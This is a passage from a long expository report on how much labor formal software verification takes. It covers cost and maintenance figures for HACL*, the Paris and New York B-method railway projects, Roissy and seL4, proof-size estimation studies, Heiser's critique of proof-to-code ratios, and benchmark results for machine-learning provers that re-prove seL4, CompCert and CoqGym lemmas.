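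*Project Everest* (Brzuska, Fromherz and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the larger project that HACL* became part of, reports that by 2025 the library had grown to about 245,000 lines of source, which produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. That is 1.8 lines of source per line of output, down from about 3.3 in 2017, partly because the developers write and prove a general construction once, then have F* generate a specialized copy for each combination of algorithms. *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) credits such techniques with helping the library pass 100,000 verified lines. In an extreme case, 40,000 lines of source cover a family of 59 protocols and could generate more than 3 million lines of C, which makes the number of verified lines a very poor measure of the work involved.

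Reuse works best when programs have a lot in common, and solvers work best when memory is simple. Cryptographic code mostly operates on arrays, which are simple, but a member of the Everest team needed more than six months to verify a doubly linked list, a basic data structure whose elements point to their neighbors. It took that long largely because of the work of tracking which memory each operation could touch. Everest's original five-year plan also included a full proof of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The team verified the part that encrypts data but never finished the machine-checked proof of the handshake, in which two computers agree on their keys. They also had to leave the translator from F* to C unverified, so users have to trust it along with F*, the solver and the C compiler.

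### Train control in Paris and New York

In the B method, engineers start with an abstract model of a program and refine it in steps until a tool can translate it into ordinary code. At each step, the tool lists the statements the engineers have to prove, and an automatic prover tries them first.

*Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021) describes this for the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris. The abstract model contains a set of occupied blocks of track, and one safety property requires a block to be in that set whenever the detectors linked to it signal a train. A computer can't store a mathematical set directly, so a refinement tool replaces it with an array of true-or-false values, one per block, and replaces operations on the set with loops. Such tools produced 64 percent of the 184,000 lines of B. They made the final code about 10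 percent less efficient but greatly reduced the development cost.

Abrial (2007), in *Formal Methods*, compares the shuttle with Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998. On Line 14, people had to guide the prover through 8.1 percent of 27,800 proofs. On the shuttle, whose program is almost twice as long, they had to guide it through 3.3 percent of 43,610. Abrial estimated this interactive work at 7.1 person-months for Line 14 and 4.6 for the shuttle by assuming that one person completes 15 interactive proofs a day.

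The shuttle project's breakdown of labor suggests that its proof work took more than 4.6 person-months in all. Proof took 29 percent of the work on the abstract model and 46 percent of the work on the concrete one, or about 27 percent of the whole project. If that were only 4.6 person-months, the whole project would have taken 17, which seems too little for a program with about 67,000 lines of hand-written B. The engineers probably spent much of the remaining proof time on other tasks, such as writing and validating 290 additional rules for the prover.

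*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014) gives fuller figures for New York's Canarsie subway line, collected from published accounts. Turning the requirements into a formal model took 28 person-months, while refinement, interactive proof and functional testing took 9 each. About half of the 55 person-months therefore went into working out and writing down what the software should do, and only 16 percent went into interactive proof.

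The savings depend on a narrow type of program. On Line 14, the engineers used B only for the safety-critical third of the software. That part runs as a single uninterruptible task, repeated every 350 milliseconds, so the proofs don't have to deal with concurrency. The shuttle's engineers considered their process suitable for logical software without floating-point numbers. Within these limits, the results were very good. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) reports that nobody found a bug in Line 14's proved software during testing or in operation. That source appears on the website of the tool the engineers used, so it isn't neutral, but Abrial also reports that all the final tests succeeded.

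### How far the cost fell

| Project | Property proved | Code size | Proof size | Effort | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, 2015 | Functional correctness and liveness of two distributed systems | 5,114 lines | 39,253 lines | 3.7 person-years, including developing the method | Annotations in Dafny, SMT solver |
| Hyperkernel, 2017 | Functional correctness of 50 handlers, isolation of processes | 7,419 lines, some of them unverified | 197 lines of invariant, no handwritten proof | Person-years missing; "several researchers about a year" | Interface without unbounded loops, SMT solver |
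| HACL*, 2017 | Functional correctness, memory safety, secret independence | 7,225 lines of generated C | 22,926 lines, including the source code | Total missing; from a person-week for a simple algorithm | Annotations in F*, SMT solver, shared proofs |
| HACL*, 2025 | The same | 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly | 245,000 lines, including source code and specifications | Missing | The same, with more generated code |
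| Paris Line 14, 1998 | Safety properties of the model, and that the code refines it | 86,000 lines of Ada | 27,800 proofs | Total missing; 7.1 person-months of interactive proof, calculated | B method |
| Roissy shuttle, about 2006 | The same | 158,000 lines of Ada | 43,610 proofs | Total missing; 4.6 person-months of interactive proof, calculated | B method, automatic refinement |
| New York Canarsie line, about 2006 | The same | More than 86,000 lines for the trains alone | Missing | 55 person-months for four phases | B method |

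Only IronFleet and the Canarsie line have an effort figure for most of the project, and their lines of code aren't comparable because only IronFleet's were written by hand. IronFleet's developers produced about 1,400 lines per person-year, compared with about 380 for seL4 and 2,000 to 2,500 for CompCert. For complicated systems code, solvers and better methods may have cut the labor per line to between a third and a quarter of seL4's, but not below the level CompCert's developers had already reached with a proof assistant and a well-chosen language.

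Shankar arrives at a similar range in *Formal Methods at Scale*. He conservatively estimates 1,500 to 3,000 lines of verified code per person-year, compared with 4,000 to 7,000 for critical software without formal methods, which means verification multiplies the labor by 1.3 to 4.7. His estimate is rough because it relies on proof-length figures that he trusts only to within a factor of ten.

### Why companies verified parts of their software

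No company in these cases proved a complete product correct, partly because a complete product is hard to replace. Brzuska and colleagues found that large verified systems take too much work to integrate and may lack features of the old system, whereas a company can swap in a single component. Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel all use cryptographic code from Everest. Since 2021, Microsoft's cloud service Azure has used another Everest tool to check the headers of every message that enters or leaves its virtual networks. This prevents attackers from exploiting errors in the code that reads those headers, but does not verify the rest of the network software.

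Specifications also influenced the choice. Cryptographic standards come with precise definitions, but when the Everest team replaced unpublished parts of Windows, they had to put substantial effort into finding out what the existing code was supposed to do. Checking only a partial property can avoid this problem. For example, every program should stay within the bounds of its arrays, so a tool can check for that without a specification of what the program is for. Microsoft's bug finders PREfix and PREfast go further and search programs of several million lines for a fixed list of errors. They prove nothing and raise false alarms, but they need very little labor per line.

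Brzuska and colleagues say that companies valued being able to read the generated C and, in an emergency, maintain it without the proofs or the people who wrote them. They add that a small trusted base was not always the main factor in adoption.

Verifying a small component can also protect a much larger system, if the component keeps the other parts separate. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes an unmanned Boeing helicopter whose mission computer ran seL4. Critical functions such as flight planning ran next to an unverified copy of Linux. Professional attackers were given full control of that copy but could not use it to affect the rest of the helicopter. The same attackers had succeeded against earlier versions of the project's test vehicles. One team's failure is weaker evidence than a proof, but it tests assumptions the proof depends on.

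### The price of a proof and the price of a bug

A proof is worth buying if it costs less than the losses and the testing it avoids. As a formula,

V < p × L + T

V is the additional cost of verification, p is how much the proof lowers the probability of a serious failure over the software's lifetime, L is the loss such a failure would cause, and T is the money saved on testing.

Two estimates of V come from nearly the same people. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2017 that verified software cost about five times as much as good embedded software without proofs. Klein had said two to three times in his 2016 talk *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. The higher figure is close to what the seL4 team spent relative to a conventional estimate, and the lower one is closer to their forecast for a second kernel.

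seL4 cost about $3.1 million. If a conventional kernel would have cost a fifth of that, V is about $2.5 million. Suppose a serious failure would cost $100 million and the proof saves nothing on testing. It then pays for itself if it lowers the probability of that failure by more than 2.5 percentage points. If verified software costs only twice as much as conventional software, V falls to about $600,000 and the threshold to 0.6 points.

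This helps explain which components get verified. A kernel or cryptographic library may run in millions of devices, so a failure could cause enormous losses, while the proof takes the same labor however many copies there are. An internal business application of the same length might take as much labor to verify but cause only minor losses when it fails. It also changes more often, and each change may require new proof work.

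The weak point of any such calculation is p. Hyperkernel's count of five preventable bugs out of eight shows that a proof can catch many of the errors that remain in a mature program, but not what those errors would have cost. National totals don't help much either. Dafny's website cites an estimate that poor software quality cost the US economy $2.08 trillion in 2020, but that figure covers software in general and doesn't indicate how much of the loss proofs could have prevented.

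The engineers on both Paris projects did no unit tests, the separate tests of each small part of a program, because the proofs took their place. Writing and running those tests for 86,000 lines of safety-critical code would have been a large expense, and avoiding them could have offset much of the cost of the proofs. Abrial gives no figure for this saving.

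## Attempts to measure and predict proof effort, 2012–2026

A company needs an estimate of what a proof will cost before it can weigh that price against the losses the proof might prevent. When the seL4 team finished its proof in 2009, nobody had a tested way to make such an estimate. From 2012 on, team members and colleagues who study software projects looked for a method in the records of their own work. In *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, the Trustworthy Systems group writes that "almost nothing is known" about estimating formal verification projects well.

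One early attempt used function points, a standard measure of a program's size based on a description of what it does for its users. For each function that seL4 offers to other programs, the researchers counted points from the user manual and compared them with the lines of C that implement the function. The correlation was only 0.19. Klein and colleagues report in their 2017 overview that the length of the abstract specification had a correlation of 0.92 with the lines of C. Function points take little account of complicated algorithms, and several seL4 functions with low counts rely on the kernel's most complicated routine, which handles deletion.

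### From lines of proof to weeks of work

A longer specification therefore goes with more C code, but most of the labor goes into the proof. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, compared the person-weeks spent on nine projects around seL4, six proofs and three specifications, with the lines of Isabelle they produced. A straight line fitted the data with an R² of 0.914. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line or curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

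They also compared each person's effort with all the lines that person had changed over time, using 24 individual contributions. The fit was just as good, with an R² of 0.93, but the slope was very different, probably because a line rewritten three times counts once in the finished proof and several times among the changes.

Other published figures can be used for a rough check, by dividing the line counts from a later release of seL4's proofs by the effort figures in the team's 2014 account. This gives about 1,000 lines per person-month for the first refinement with its invariants, 1,100 for the integrity proof, and 480 for the confidentiality proof. Half of the effort on the confidentiality proof went into reworking existing material, and excluding that half raises its figure to about 960. The line counts date from a few years after most of the work, so the close agreement may be partly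 luck.

Lines of proof are thus a decent measure of labor for one group of people writing Isabelle by hand, but there is little reason to expect them to be one when AI agents write the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents wrote about 260 lines of Rocq for every prompt the two researchers typed.

### From the statement to the proof

Proof length is a poor basis for forecasting even human effort, because nobody knows it until the proof is finished. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues therefore studied the size of the statement to be proved, which is available earlier. They analyzed 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof, from four parts of the seL4 verification and two other Isabelle projects.

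*Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) defines the size of a statement as the number of different definitions needed to write it, including the definitions inside those definitions. Suppose A has size 100, B has size 200, A and B share no definitions, and C means "not A or not B". Then C has size 303, which counts 300 from A and B, one each for "not" and "or", and one for C. The size of a proof is its own length plus the length of every lemma in the project that it relies on. If a 3-line proof uses a lemma that takes 11 lines, its size is 14.

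In this raw form, the measure exaggerates some statements. "C or not C" has size 305, yet it is true whatever C means, so its proof never looks inside C. The researchers defined an idealised size that leaves out every definition the proof doesn't use, which brings this statement down to 2. They then fitted a curve of the form

lines of proof = a × size² + b × size + c

to each project separately. The last column of the table puts the size of each project's final theorem into that project's own curve.

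| Project | Lemmas | R² with raw size | R² with idealised size | Idealised size of the final theorem | Lines in its proof | Lines according to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, invariants | 2,790 | 0.845 | 0.937 | 949 | 32,214 | 34,900 |
| seL4, first refinement | 4,143 | 0.724 | 0.799 | 1,746 | 67,856 | 57,100 |
| seL4, integrity | 724 | 0.735 | 0.889 | 1,083 | 8,116 | 6,100 |
| seL4, confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.154 | 0.730 | 1,323 | 19,579 | 9,200 |
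| JinjaThreads, a Java-like language | 5,215 | 0.457 | 0.694 | 453 | 39,821 | 16,900 |
| A SAT solver | 481 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 57 | 21,788 | 9,200 |

The fits are less useful for forecasting than they look. A manager needs an estimate for the final theorem, and in three of the six projects the curve gives less than half the lines that theorem took, even though the curve was fitted to that same project. The idealised size is also known only after the proof is done. Klein and colleagues reply that an experienced engineer could strike out the obviously irrelevant definitions in advance, which seems plausible, though they didn't test it. The 15,018 lemmas are also far from independent, since a big lemma's proof includes the proofs of many smaller ones, so the sample is in some ways closer to six observations than to 15,000.

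### What a quadratic relation means for a bigger system

If a proof's length grows with the square of its statement's length, doubling the statement quadruples the proof. Under the full equation for seL4's invariants, doubling the definitions from 949 to 1,898 raises the estimate from 34,900 lines of proof to 147,600, or 4.2 times as many. If labor also grows in proportion to lines of proof, seL4's two refinement proofs, which took 11 person-years, would take about 44 for a kernel with twice the specification, compared with 22 for two separate kernels of the original size.

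The larger kernel would also have about twice as much C, so its labor per line of code and its proof-to-code ratio would both double, even though the team would be no less productive.

Matichuk's explanation is that verifying n properties over k lines of code means showing that each line respects each property, which takes work proportional to n × k. In seL4, a new feature usually brings its own invariants, which every older feature has to preserve, so n and k grow together. By this argument, doubling the code while the properties stayed the same would only double the work.

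The relation doesn't hold for proofs in general. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis on a public library of 215 Isabelle projects. About half had an R² below 0.5 or too few lemmas to fit a curve, and only 50 had an R² above 0.7. In one project, a formal language definition was so large that it accounted for most of the size of every lemma mentioning it, so most lemmas were the same size however long their proofs were. The best fits were mostly in software verification, which supports the seL4 group's finding for that field. But the coefficient a ranged from 0.07 to 21.29 among these best fits, so a curve fitted to one project may be wrong by a factor of hundreds for another.

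Klein and colleagues acknowledge this and list further gaps. The earlier studies measured specifications in lines, and nobody has shown that the number of definitions in a statement tracks that measure. The specification also changes during the proof, so its final size is unknown at the start. They suggest starting with the figures from a similar project and correcting them as the work proceeds. No such method will work for every program. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and proving that the search never succeeds means proving the theorem.

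### Heiser's case against the proof-to-code ratio

Papers about new verified systems often compare the systems' proof-to-code ratios with seL4's and present a lower ratio as progress. Gernot Heiser objects to this and calls the ratio "a meaningless metric" in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog microkerneldude.

His main example is a function that sorts a list of integers. A weak specification might require only a list of integers in ascending order, with the same length as the input. A function that ignores the input's values and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every number in the result to occur in the input rules that out, but the function could still turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. A full specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. The same sorting code can satisfy all three specifications, but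 the proof gets longer each time, so the most thorough verification has the worst ratio. The ratio also depends on the choice of algorithm, because sorting programs of very different lengths can satisfy the same specification.

Heiser then takes a comparison from a peer-reviewed paper, which he does not name, and adds the sizes of the specifications. The sizes below are in thousands of lines. The last column divides proof size by the square of specification size, which is the fairer comparison if the quadratic relation holds.

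| System | Method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Proof assistant | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | Proof assistant | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 | 48 |
| SeKVM | Proof assistant | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | SMT solver | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Unnamed system X | SMT solver | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 | 14 |
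| Unnamed system Y | SMT solver | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

seL4 needed three times as much proof as SeKVM by the ordinary ratio, but slightly less by the last column. Ironclad and system Y still do much better than the systems verified with proof assistants, so the solver's advantage seems real, although system X does not share it by this measure. Heiser suspects that X is too small for the quadratic term to dominate. He warns against reading much into six systems, and the studies behind the quadratic relation covered only Isabelle, so the last column is at best a rough correction.

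The inputs are also unreliable. System Y had a ratio of 7.5 in the published table and 2.3 after its authors supplied updated figures. Heiser counts 165,000 lines of proof for seL4 because, he says, the usual 200,000 include automatically generated proofs, but Trustworthy Systems describes all 200,000 as manually written.

Heiser also applies the quadratic relation to modular design. If a system splits into four independent modules of equal size, each needs a proof one-sixteenth the size of the original, and the four together need a quarter. In practice the reduction is smaller, because the modules' specifications add up to more than the original and someone has to prove that the modules work together. The arithmetic fits CompCert's separate passes, but Heiser doubts that modular design could help seL4. Every kernel he has seen that was supposedly similar but easier to verify gave up some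 generality or performance, as Hyperkernel did when its designers removed unbounded loops from the interface.

Within one project, a team can still use the ratio of proof to code in finished modules to estimate proof length for similar ones, provided the tools, the people and the strength of the specification stay the same. It can then convert lines into weeks at its own measured rate. Proof length also helps compare two proofs of the same theorem about the same code. Matichuk wrote Eisbach, a language for automating repetitive steps in Isabelle, and used it to shorten existing seL4 proofs. Since the theorems didn't change, the shorter text reflects a real reduction in effort, minus the work of building the automation.

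### Seventeen years of upkeep

All of these studies deal with the first version of a proof, but proofs have to be updated when the program changes. A slide in Klein's 2016 talk credits a colleague with the conclusion "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever." The seL4 team took about four years to build and verify the kernel, and they and their successors have maintained the proofs since 2009.

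Asked whether the work was sustainable, Gerwin Klein (2015) described the early years. Changes came from new features, simpler interfaces, better performance and new properties to prove, but not from bugs in the verified code, a frequent reason for changes in ordinary software. He called updating the proofs significant but manageable work, and said that requests for features outside the team's plans had to come with funding. The effort for many updates was easy to estimate. However, a change to something central could invalidate much of the proof, and he called predicting the effort in general "a bit of a black art". The best-documented case is the single-use reply capability, which took a person-year of repairs.

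The proof that must be maintained has also grown, from 200,000 lines in 2009 to around 500,000 in 2015 and more than a million by 2022, according to *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022). Much of this growth comes from new properties and new processors, not maintenance, but later changes can break any of the added lines.

Many small changes can add up to a lot of proof work. *Reducing the reliance on verification experts for seL4 proofs* (Klein, 2023) reports that when someone adapts the kernel to a new circuit board, an expert needs between a few days and a few weeks to update the proof, because the specification contains fixed values such as the board's memory regions and device addresses. Each new board also adds a version of the proof to maintain, and checking one version takes more than six hours. In 2023, only 6 of the 32 supported platforms were verified. Klein's remedy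 was to prove the theorem once for all values that meet certain conditions, so that a new board would need only an automatic check of those conditions. By 2024 Proofcraft, where Klein is chief scientist, counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified. The seL4 Foundation still warns that each new platform brings an ongoing cost, which includes validating its verification.

Larger changes take years. In June 2026 Proofcraft (2026) announced a proof of functional correctness for seL4's mixed-criticality configuration on RISC-V processors. This configuration lets critical and less critical programs share a processor by giving each a budget of processor time. Proofcraft calls it the largest new feature of seL4, with wide-ranging changes to the code and interface. Klein had listed the proof as under way in 2023, so it took at least two and a half years. The company will adapt the proof to 64-bit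 Arm processors in a program funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

The second major result of 2026 concerns those Arm processors, also known as AArch64. Andronick wrote in 2022 that work on their proofs was just starting. Klein forecast the functional correctness proof for March 2024, and Proofcraft announced it on April 1, so experts can evidently forecast some such work very well. The integrity proof followed in April 2025 and the confidentiality proof in August 2026, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The three proofs took about four years, even though the kernel already had them on another processor.

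Proofcraft gave no staffing figures or sums of money in either 2026 announcement, so outsiders can't convert these years into person-years. The company also didn't mention AI assistance, so its engineers may or may not have used any.

In June 2026 Proofcraft also relaxed a restriction that the confidentiality proof had imposed on users. The proof had required a fixed schedule, compiled into the kernel, that gave each group of programs the same slices of time for as long as the system ran, which made the protection hard to use. The new version can switch between several schedules, such as one for startup and one for normal operation, and Proofcraft verified it along with the code.

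A recurring cost like this limits how much a cheaper first proof can save. Over t years, the total is

C = P + u × t

where P is the cost of the first proof and u is the yearly cost of upkeep. Nobody has published u for seL4. Suppose it were 2 person-years. With P at 20.5, the total over ten years would be 40.5 person-years. If AI cut P by nine-tenths and left u alone, the total would still be about 22, a saving of 46 percent. Whether AI also lowers u, by repairing broken proofs, therefore matters about as much as whether it can write new ones.

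### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The most useful comparison between verification before and after AI would have two teams prove the same property of the same code. The sorting example shows why the property matters. Code size matters because, under the quadratic relation, a program of 2,200 lines, a quarter of seL4's length, would take a sixteenth of the labor. A project of that size could therefore take a quarter of seL4's labor per line with no improvement in method.

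Even two projects from the same group are hard to compare. The low effort per line reported for the file system in Cogent is based on a proof of only two operations. Klein and colleagues caution that finishing the proof might reveal further invariants, which would increase the effort needed for the part already done.

The two teams should also trust the same components to be correct. A proof that relies on a compiler, a solver or an unverified translator takes less work than one that doesn't, but it guarantees less. If the trusted components differ, the comparison should at least include an estimate of the work needed to eliminate the difference.

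Tool building can change the result by almost as much as the choice of method. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's work on xv6 took at most about 0.08 person-years per 1,000 lines, compared with 2.4 for seL4 including its tools and libraries, a ratio of about 28. But they started with an existing processor model and a mature proof assistant. The ratio falls to about 15 if the seL4 figure includes only the 11 person-years for the refinement proofs. Neither ratio isolates the effect of AI, since the kernels, theorems and trusted bases all differ.

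Finally, both totals should cover the same period of upkeep and the same changes to the program. A proof that is cheap to write but breaks at every change may cost more over ten years than an expensive one that is easy to repair.

Proving an old theorem again would meet most of these conditions, but the second team would have an advantage because the first has already found the invariants and corrected the specification. Porting seL4 from one processor to another would be a better test. The team has done this several times with nearly the same theorems, code and tools, and is about to do it again for the mixed-criticality proof. If Proofcraft published the hours for that port and for an earlier one done without AI, the difference would be more informative than any ratio between unrelated systems.

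## Trained provers on existing verification proofs, 2019–2026

Recording experts' hours is expensive, so most research on AI proof writing uses a cheaper experiment. Researchers take a lemma from a finished project, delete its human proof and ask a system to prove it again. The lemma's statement and the surrounding definitions and earlier lemmas stay the same. Because the proof assistant checks every attempt, researchers can repeat this for thousands of lemmas without judging any proof themselves. The result is a success rate, the share of lemmas the system proved.

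### Predicting the next step

A proof script is a series of commands called tactics, and after each one the proof assistant displays the goals that remain. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification with Proof Assistants* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) illustrates this in Rocq with the theorem that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. An induction tactic splits the theorem into two goals. The first, 0 + 0 = 0, follows by calculation. For the second, the user assumes the statement for some number and must prove it for the next. One tactic simplifies this goal, another rewrites it using the assumption, and a third completes the proof because both sides are now identical.

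Researchers can cut a finished proof into training examples, each pairing the current goals with the tactic a person chose next. A model trained on these pairs suggests tactics for new goals. A search program tries the suggestions in the proof assistant, continues from the ones that work, and backs up when it gets stuck.

Yang and Deng (2019), in *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants*, tested this design on CoqGym, their collection of 71,000 human proofs from 123 Rocq projects. None of the 13,137 test theorems came from a project their model, ASTactic, had trained on. Proofs in the collection averaged nine steps, and at each step the prover could cite any of about 10,000 existing facts. ASTactic proved 12.2 percent of the test theorems, compared with 4.9 percent for Rocq's built-in automation. Combined with external automatic provers, it proved 30.0 percent.

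*Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Stern, Alhessi and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to CompCert. Its system, Proverbot9001, trained on 162 of the compiler's files and attempted the 501 theorems in 13 others. In one example, it generated three tactics, ran all three, and generated more from each result, following the most likely branch first. It abandoned a branch when the goals there were at least as hard as goals it had already met. Proverbot9001 proved 97 theorems (19.4 percent) on its own and 138 with the help of solvers. Its model predicted the human author's tactic only 32 percent of the time, so the search had to compensate for many wrong predictions.

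Later systems gave the model more information or let it write more at once. Rango (Thompson and Ferreira, 2024) looks up similar proofs and potentially useful facts in the same project before every step. Adding the similar proofs increased the number of theorems it proved by 47 percent. Other systems start with a whole proof written by a language model and then repair it. Bayazıt and colleagues cite an earlier study of Verdi, a Rocq framework for distributed systems, in which GPT-3.5 failed on 520 of 579 theorems. It often used induction where appropriate but couldn't produce the right tactics for the resulting goals. PALM handles such details with a conventional program that repairs failing steps and backtracks when it can't repair them.

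*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) collects the results of earlier systems for Rocq, and the table shows six of them. The paper's own system, Aria, proved every lemma it was given.

| System | Year | How it builds a proof | Test set | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTactic | 2019 | Trained model predicts steps in a search | 13,137 theorems from CoqGym | 12.2% |
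| Proverbot9001 | 2020 | Trained model predicts steps in a search | 501 theorems from CompCert | 19.4% |
| PALM | 2024 | Language model writes a whole proof, a program repairs it | 10,842 theorems from CoqGym | 40.4% |
| COPRA | 2024 | General language model chooses steps and backtracks | 118 of the 501 CompCert theorems | 48.3% |
| Rango | 2025 | Trained model predicts steps, with retrieval | 10,396 theorems from CoqStoq, a newer collection | 32.0% |
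| Cobblestone | 2026 | Language model writes a whole proof, failing parts become subgoals | 100 theorems from CoqGym | 48% |

These percentages aren't comparable across systems, because the test sets differ in size, difficulty and how closely they resemble the training data. Proverbot9001, for example, was trained on most of CompCert and tested on the rest, while ASTactic was tested on projects that weren't in its training data.

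### Re-proving seL4

Testing a prover on seL4 is slow because checking one new proof in the original environment can take dozens of minutes. *Selene* (2024) introduced a way to isolate a lemma from the rest of the project, which usually cuts the check to a few seconds. GPT-4 proved 27.06 percent of the 340 lemmas in *Selene*'s test. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this as the best result on seL4 before 2026.

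The lemmas in that test were fairly easy. Their human proofs had one to five lines, and nearly 40 percent had only one. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, tried the same method with GPT-4o on a broader set of seL4 theorems and proved 5.6 percent. That set, of 29,125 theorems, came from *FVEL* (2024). A model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on proofs from that set, had proved only 88 of 1,077 test theorems.

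In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues did much better with AutoReal, a model of the same size. It is small enough to run on a company's own computers, so organizations that can't send their code to an outside provider can use it. They started from FVEL's record of the goals before and after each step of the human proofs and had a language model explain every step, which produced about 200,000 explanations. They then trained AutoReal to write a whole proof at once, with an explanation after each step. The explanations were meant to teach it how tactics change the goals, so that it could keep track of the goals without consulting Isabelle along the way.

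AutoReal also received the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. For example, it had to prove lec_ex_cap_to, a lemma about a kernel function that looks up a list of capabilities. The lemma states that every capability the function returns has a matching entry in a capability table. AutoReal received the function's definition and mapME_set, an existing lemma about operations that go through a list. Its proof first replaced the function's name with the definition, which exposed the pass through the list, and then used mapME_set to reduce the claim about the whole list to a claim about each capability in it. The proof finished with simplification and wp, a tactic that works backward from a postcondition to what must hold beforehand.

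The experiment supplied mapME_set, and finding it in a library of thousands of lemmas may have been the hardest part of that proof. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of help on 105 theorems about invariants. Without the relevant definitions and lemmas, the untrained model proved 1 theorem and the trained model proved 24. With them, the untrained model proved 6 and the trained model proved 57.

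AutoReal proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67 percent) in at most 256 attempts each, and 37.12 percent in at most five. The 660 were all the theorems in ten files that the seL4 repository lists as important, one for each of ten kinds of proof. They amount to about 1 percent of the roughly 67,000 theorem-style declarations that *PROMISE* (2026), another project on proving seL4 lemmas, found in the repository. Apart from a file with a single theorem, which it failed to prove, AutoReal did worst on the refinement proof for the C code, where it proved 13 of 46. Its 341 successful proofs contain 670 steps, or about two each.

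He and colleagues returned to step-by-step search in a system they presented at the OSDI conference in July 2026. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 182,000 pairs of goals and next steps from seL4. For each set of goals, the model suggests 128 steps, and Isabelle tries them. If a step cites a fact that doesn't exist, the system substitutes existing facts with similar names. If the step's tactic doesn't fit, the system combines the cited facts with other common tactics.

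The system then discards duplicates and goals for which a counterexample exists. In one proof about adding signed numbers, the model suggested 8,445 steps. About 44 percent led to duplicates, and just over half of the remaining goals were impossible to prove. The system ranks what is left by

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

where p₁ to p_L are the probabilities the model assigned to the L steps so far. Dividing by L keeps long proofs from scoring badly merely because they have more steps. If the search runs out of attempts, the system passes its 16 best sets of remaining goals to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends goals to external automatic provers and turns their answers back into Isabelle proofs.

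The lemma same_object_as_commute shows how these parts work together. It states that if one capability refers to the same object as another, the reverse is also true. The human proof reduces this to an implication in one direction and finishes with an automatic tactic. The search explored seven ways of breaking up the problem and chose to split it into one case for each kind of capability. Simplification left a few cases, and Sledgehammer proved each in one line.

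The system proved 77.6 percent of the theorems in three test sets, compared with 40.3 percent for Sledgehammer alone. (The published counts, 2,167 proved and 692 unproved, give 75.8 percent.) It proved 69.8 percent of theorems from parts of seL4 excluded from its training data. Successful proofs took 139 minutes on average, but more than half took under ten.

This system may not be exactly half again as good as AutoReal, because He and colleagues used different theorems. They also let their system consult Isabelle at every step, but didn't tell it which lemmas the human proof had used.

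Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed when He and colleagues tried them on a seL4 lemma with a three-step human proof. Even after several rounds of error messages, both failed because they misused the wp proof method and cited lemmas that don't exist. Newer models have since replaced both, and the researchers suggested that a large model with access to proof tools might take over parts of their system.

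### Writing the program and the proof together

Some benchmarks come closer to building new software. They give the model a specification and ask for a program and its proof, or give it a plain-language description and ask for the specification too. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), with more than 12,000 specifications, is the largest listed in *P³*'s (2026) comparison of such benchmarks. When it came out in September 2025, language models solved 82.2 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2 percent in Verus and 26.8 percent in Lean.

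The Lean score soon became outdated. Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026) tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks. In roughly the original setup, with five tries and no reasoning or search tools, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 percent, hardly more than the 22.5 percent GPT-5 had solved earlier. When Yao let GPT-5.4 reason, remember its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60.3 percent with ten calls to the model and 95.0 percent with fifty. The low scores in the old setup were therefore a poor measure of what the model could do with ordinary tools.

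Models can also solve nearly all the problems in several benchmarks that supply the program and require only the proof. When DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs, was released, the best model solved 68 percent. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that in a later evaluation the best single model solved about 89 percent, and all the models combined solved 96 percent.

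VeriContest consists of 1,007 programming-competition problems in Rust, and the best model in its original evaluation proved 13.95 percent on the first attempt. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues later had models prove the same kind of theorems in Lean instead of Verus (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, October 2026). Every current frontier model they tried proved nearly all of a ten-theorem sample, and asking for more reasoning effort mostly raised the cost. The sample is tiny, and some of the improvement may come from the change of tool.

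Verifying small programs also takes different skills from verifying large systems. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) compared an older set of short Rust programs with 849 proof tasks from real systems verified in Verus. The older tasks averaged 32 lines, including everything the proof depended on, and mostly required loop invariants. The system tasks averaged 947 lines, about half of them specification. They had hardly any loops and relied much more on helper lemmas.

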